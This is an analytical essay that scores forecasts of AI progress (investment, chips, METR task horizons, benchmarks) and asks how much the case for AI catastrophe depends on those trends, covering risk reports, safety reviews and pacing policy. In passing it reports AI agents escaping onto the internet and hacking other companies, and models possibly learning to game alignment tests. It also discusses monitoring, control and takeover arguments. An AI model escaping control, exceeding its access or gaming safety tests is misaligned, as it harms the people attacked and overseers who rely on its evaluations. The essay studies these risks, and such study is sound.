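Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series made unusually specific forecasts of money, chips and electricity. The 2025 forecasts below are interpolated between his figures for 2024 and 2026, and the 2025 outcomes are estimates from public data up to June 2025.

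| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI, 2025 | About $300 billion | About $320 billion planned by four companies, not all for AI |
| AI chips produced, 2025 | 15 to 20 million | 12 to 16 million |
| Largest training cluster, mid-2025 | 300,000 chips | 100,000 to 150,000 chips |
| AI's share of US electricity, 2025 | About 3% | 2.3 to 2.9%, including capacity under contract |
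| AI revenue of a leading company, early 2025 | $10 billion a year | $13 billion at Microsoft |
| AI revenue of a leading company, mid-2026 | $100 billion a year | About $65 billion at Anthropic in September |

Industry-wide totals were close to Aschenbrenner's forecasts, but the largest single cluster had only a third to a half of the chips he expected. Revenue looked like his clearest miss in March 2026, when the best figure was $60 billion, but later figures make the miss look smaller. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. Neither company had reached that alone, but if Anthropic's revenue grows five- to sevenfold a year, as the AI Futures Project expects, it would go from $65 billion to $100 billion in about three months. Aschenbrenner's forecast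 would then have come true about half a year late, after revenue rose roughly 50-fold from his starting figure of $2 billion in early 2024.

He did worse where he had no trend to extend. He expected freely downloadable models to fall behind, a forecast that depended on a judgement about how companies would guard their methods. But by 2026 the best Chinese downloadable models were only about three to six months behind the leading models.

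His central claim, that models could plausibly do an AI researcher's work by 2027, is still unresolved, though the evidence for it is much stronger than in 2024. METR estimates that AI has helped Anthropic double its pace, and Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. Yet none of the six models Epoch AI tested in November met its standard for an employee. Accurate forecasts of investment and chip production can't settle the question, just as Moravec's accurate forecast of computing power didn't.

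### Forecasts made for 2026

Cotra's January forecast is a cleaner test because she gave a range. She predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March she thought this was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of METR's 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, and Cotra now guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by December.

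METR's November figure of about 40 hours is at the upper end of her January range and well below her March guess. She gave too much weight to the slow trend in her first forecast and seems to have overcorrected in her second, although METR's change of tasks makes the comparison rough. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours and doubling every 4.3 months would have given a little over 40 hours for the end of the year. In this case, extending the recent trend unchanged gave a better forecast than either of an expert's adjustments to it.

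Todd scored a wider set of forecasts in October, including ones he had made on a forecasting panel in August 2025.

| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| METR's 80% horizon | Todd: 6 hours | On track |
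| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

He had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. Correcting the test explains only part of his error. Even if the 42% of original problems with mistakes had all been impossible to get right, 94% of the sound ones would be about 55% of the original test, far above 32%.

Todd attributes his misses to two mistakes, neither of which came from trusting trends too much. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points, when on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

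Forecasters did worst on mathematical discovery, where they had no good trend to extrapolate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, and he now writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

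Other results are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Todd's forecast that AI companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output yet.

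### From a few good years to the next few

These results come from the same two years, the same few companies and largely the same change in training methods. If reinforcement learning had stopped working in 2025, most of the forecasts would have failed, so a dozen good results are much weaker evidence than a dozen independent ones. Many of the misses were also in the same direction, with progress faster than forecast. They count against the view that extrapolation exaggerates progress, but growth that repeatedly exceeds the trend line is also evidence that the trend's slope isn't constant.

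A simple calculation gives a sense of how far such a record can reach. Suppose a trend can break at any time, at a constant but unknown rate, and that every rate seemed equally likely at the start. If the trend has lasted n years without breaking, the chance that it lasts another m years is

n / (n + m)

The faster horizon trend has lasted about two years. Under this rule, it has a 75% chance of lasting the roughly eight more months needed to reach a task horizon of one working month, a 50% chance of lasting two more years and a 29% chance of lasting five. Moore's law, after 40 years, would have had an 89% chance of lasting five more. A break could make growth faster or slower, and the one clear break in the horizon trend so far, in 2024, made it faster. The rule uses only the trend's age, so good evidence about the trend's cause would justify different numbers.

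Long extrapolations also reach kinds of task that the past record doesn't cover. Cotra points out that nobody can usefully divide a one-hour debugging job among several people, whereas a project of many months usually breaks into parts of a few weeks each. In the extreme case, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some of them managing the others, and the horizon would rise very quickly. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. The training-data explanation suggests that growth would slow instead, since examples of year-long projects are scarce. The growth of horizons from seconds to a working week gives little evidence about which effect will be stronger.

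## How much of the case for danger rests on the trends

Someone could reject every forecast based on METR's chart and still think that AI might cause a catastrophe, because the forecast is only part of the case. The full case is that people can build very capable AI, that they will do so soon, and that such AI would be dangerous. "Very capable" here means able to do research and most other intellectual work better than the best people.

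Trends in compute, test scores and task horizons are mainly evidence about whether such AI is near. They also give some support to the claim that it is possible, since models have kept improving past the level where Yudkowsky and others suspected they would stall. But that claim doesn't depend on the trends, because human brains are physical systems that do research.

The trend charts contain no data about danger. Two models with the same 40-hour horizon could differ in whether they follow instructions when nobody is watching. A short horizon limits the harm a model can do alone, because a model that fails at week-long tasks would probably fail at a plan lasting months. A long horizon is therefore necessary for some kinds of danger, but it isn't evidence that a model would do harm.

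### Multiplying the two chances

Let p be the chance that very capable AI arrives by some date, and q the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it arrives. If the catastrophe would follow soon after the arrival, then

P(catastrophe by the date) = p · q

The table shows the result for some invented values, with 2035 as the date.

| Chance of arrival by 2035 (p) | q = 1% | q = 10% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
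| 30% | 0.3% | 3% | 15% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 6% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 9% | 45% |

Going from the top row to the bottom triples the risk, and from the left column to the right multiplies it by 50. Evidence from trends affects p, which can't exceed 100%. For someone who already puts p at 60%, a steeper trend could therefore raise their estimate of the risk by at most two-thirds.

The trend matters more for earlier dates. One forecaster might give a 5% chance of arrival by the end of 2028 and another 80%, a 16-fold difference. As the date moves further away, p, the chance of arrival by that date, approaches the chance that anyone ever builds such AI, and the speed of progress has less and less effect on it.

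Speed can also affect q, because a later arrival leaves more time for safety research. Suppose q is 30% if the AI arrives by the end of 2028 and 10% if it arrives from 2029 to 2035. A fast forecast gives a 60% chance of arrival in the first period and a 30% chance of arrival in the second, for a total risk of 21%. A slow forecast gives 10% and 80%, for a total of 11%. Both forecasts put the chance of arrival by 2035 at 90%, but the fast one implies nearly twice the risk.

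People who publish a single risk estimate usually don't split it into these factors. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. A 10% risk could be a 90% chance of arrival times an 11% chance of catastrophe, or 20% times 50%. News of faster progress would barely change the estimate in the first case but could double it in the second.

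The formula also leaves out harm from less capable AI. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report treats chemical and biological weapons as a separate threat from misalignment and automated research. A model might help someone make a weapon long before it could run a research team, and METR's chart doesn't show when it could give that help.

### What remains of each position without the trend

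Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hardly use trends in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue from how developers make AI. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a model until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals by hand. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training, so they expect a superhuman AI to end up with goals that nobody intended. It would then have reason to take resources that people need, and people who lost to it would get no second attempt. The book gives no date, and a tenfold slowdown in progress would make its argument less urgent without undermining any step of it.

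This argument is weakest at the step from "training doesn't guarantee the intended goals" to "the actual goals would be deadly", and the events of 2026 bear on that step more directly than any trend. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet and by July were hacking other companies. These incidents show that agents can pursue aims their developers never approved, but they don't establish what a far more capable system would want, and people disagree about the cause. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that similar incidents with its own model were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later walked the letter back.

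Aschenbrenner's argument depends on AGI arriving soon. He wants AI companies to start protecting their secrets from China now, and he expects the US government to be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. If AGI were 30 years away, today's secrets would be worthless by then. AI 2027 depends on how quickly AI improves. In its catastrophic ending, a company finds signs that its AI is misaligned but carries on because a Chinese rival is only months behind. If each generation of AI took five years to build instead of a few months, the company could investigate without falling a generation behind. Without the trend, both works would still describe a danger that would arise if AI research sped up suddenly during a race, but they would give much less reason to act this year.

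The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are at the opposite extreme from Yudkowsky and Soares, but the argument of their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) could also hold without the trend. They accept that AI methods may improve quickly, but argue that organisations take decades to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so fast progress on tests needn't bring fast change in the wider world. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power. They argue that a highly capable system can do little harm if people limit its access, monitor it and keep the means to shut it down, so control doesn't have to depend on giving it the right goals.

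The argument about slow adoption is weakest inside AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic suggests that this matters. The argument is stronger elsewhere, since agents still fall short of an employee's standard on much ordinary work. The escapes at OpenAI are stronger evidence against the separate argument about control than a rising test score is.

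Amodei and Mowshowitz both expect rapid progress but disagree about the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks that even the best practice Anthropic aims for is "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Their dispute is about q, so another year of data on METR's chart wouldn't settle it.

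Better evidence about q is hard to get. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

### Low risk because of limited ability

METR's recent reviews of Anthropic illustrate how far current judgements of safety depend on what models can't do. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment is unlikely because the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

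In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that their methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions.

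METR had reasoned the same way in May about Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted that conclusion only because later tests, and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field, indicated that the model couldn't do the work.

If safety depends on a model being unable to cause a catastrophe, gains in capability can greatly increase the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance that it would try if it could, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail. If these chances are independent, the risk is 0.05%. Once the model is certainly able, the risk rises a hundredfold to 5%, even with the same goals and safeguards.

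Trends matter here because they indicate how long the judgement will hold. Suppose a model would need a task horizon ten times as long as today's to do serious harm alone. Reaching it would take 3.3 doublings, or about 12 months at METR's latest rate of 3.6 months per doubling and 23 months at the old rate of seven months. If the model actually needs only five times today's horizon, the times fall to about 8 and 16 months.

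Reviews use up part of that time. On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreeing that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. By the time the review came out, nearly four months had passed, enough for one doubling at the latest rate. Cotra goes further and writes that it is hard to bound the risk confidently "even over a horizon of months".

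METR has also used the trend as evidence of safety. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found them too easy to set an upper limit on what the model could do. But the results were consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic supported that reading. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

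This is the same extrapolation that worries forecasters, used here to reassure. A critic who thinks the trend is worthless as a warning can't consistently accept it as reassurance. Reassurance is also the riskier use, because an upper bound is supposed to catch a model far above the trend. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all justify releasing models partly by setting upper bounds on their risk. If no test is hard enough to set an upper bound, a company has to rely on the trend, or on its safeguards and alignment training, which METR found much less convincing.

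### Where trends enter policy

Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research concerns a doubling of the rate of AI progress, so crossing it depends on the slope of a trend rather than any one test score. METR thinks it plausible that the July models had already crossed it.

Trend lines are slow to reveal that progress has sped up. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, normally rises by 14 points a year, and a new record has to be about six points above the trend line before it falls outside Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval. If the pace doubled, the best score would take about five months to get that far above the line. By then it would have risen by ten months' worth of normal progress. Public estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so they don't establish whether it has reached a doubling. Internal data on how much research AI is doing could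 give an earlier warning, but outsiders can't check most of it.

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026, depends less on measurement. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers want the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. AISN's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, from the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, explains that a company or country that slows alone lets its competitors race ahead, so all of them need a way to verify that the others are keeping to an agreement. OpenAI's statement on the letter, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives rapid acceleration as the reason pacing may become necessary but names no date, so a signer could expect the need to arise in 2027 or in 2040.

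Amodei relies on the trend more openly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he contrasts slow political institutions with the speed of AI. Within four years, models went from hardly being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for a slowdown, and his first reason was how fast AI had been advancing since about the summer.

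His November essay proposes a legal "speed limit", a wait before a new, stronger model may help to build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, puts the wait at 60 to 90 days, citing Reuters. Anthropic is starting with a voluntary wait of 14 days. If new models come six months apart, 14 days adds at most 8% to the cycle. A fixed wait has a much larger effect if the cycle keeps getting shorter, as in the toy feedback loop where the first block of progress takes six months and each later block takes half as long as the one before, with a wait added before every block.

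| Wait before each block | Time to complete ten blocks |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| 14 days | 17 months |
| 60 days | 32 months |
| 90 days | 42 months |

With any fixed wait, the loop never reaches infinity, because each block takes at least as long as the wait. The table overstates the delay, since researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. It still shows why such a rule could impose little burden now but become important later. The rule would create inside AI companies some of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor expect elsewhere.

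Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If task horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 30% in six weeks. The delay responds to the state of the safeguards, so it makes sense whatever one thinks of the trend, though a faster trend means that the delay sets the company back further and gives the safeguards less time to catch up.

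### Preparing without a date

Uncertainty about timing usually strengthens the case for starting slow preparations. Suppose a safeguard takes three years to build. Someone certain that very capable AI will arrive in 2032 can wait two years and still finish in time, while someone certain that it will arrive in 2028 may see no point in starting. Someone who thinks either date is possible has a good reason to start now. Wide forecasts also include early dates. In August, Lifland's range for the arrival of an automated coder extended to 2070, but he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by June 2027.

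Uncertainty has the opposite effect for a measure that people can use only once. Suppose governments could enforce a single one-year pause, which would help only in the year before the dangerous system arrives. If they knew the year, they could time the pause perfectly. If the arrival were equally likely in any of the next ten years, a pause now would have a 10% chance of coming at the right time, with the same drawbacks. Uncertainty about the date is therefore an argument against using the pause today and for building the ability to pause later, which is what the letter's signers asked for. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that restricting who may develop AI would concentrate power, and they prefer measures that make society more resilient whenever advanced AI arrives.

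Another approach is to agree in advance on what to do when models reach a given level of ability. Open Philanthropy notes in a request for research proposals that such if-then commitments are "compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress". People can agree on the level that should trigger a response even if they disagree by decades about when models will reach it. However, the commitments depend on accurate tests, and Kinniment and colleagues report that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

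The speed of progress also determines how early the trigger has to come. Suppose a company tests its models every three months, its tests can understate a task horizon by a factor of two, and its safeguards take six months to put in place. In the worst case, nine months pass between the last test below the trigger and the day the safeguards are ready. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons grow 5.7-fold in that time, so with the twofold testing error, the trigger has to be set at about one-eleventh of the dangerous level. At seven months per doubling, about one-fifth would be enough. If the company set its trigger by the older seven-month rate but horizons doubled every 3.6 months, its safeguards could be ready about four months too late.
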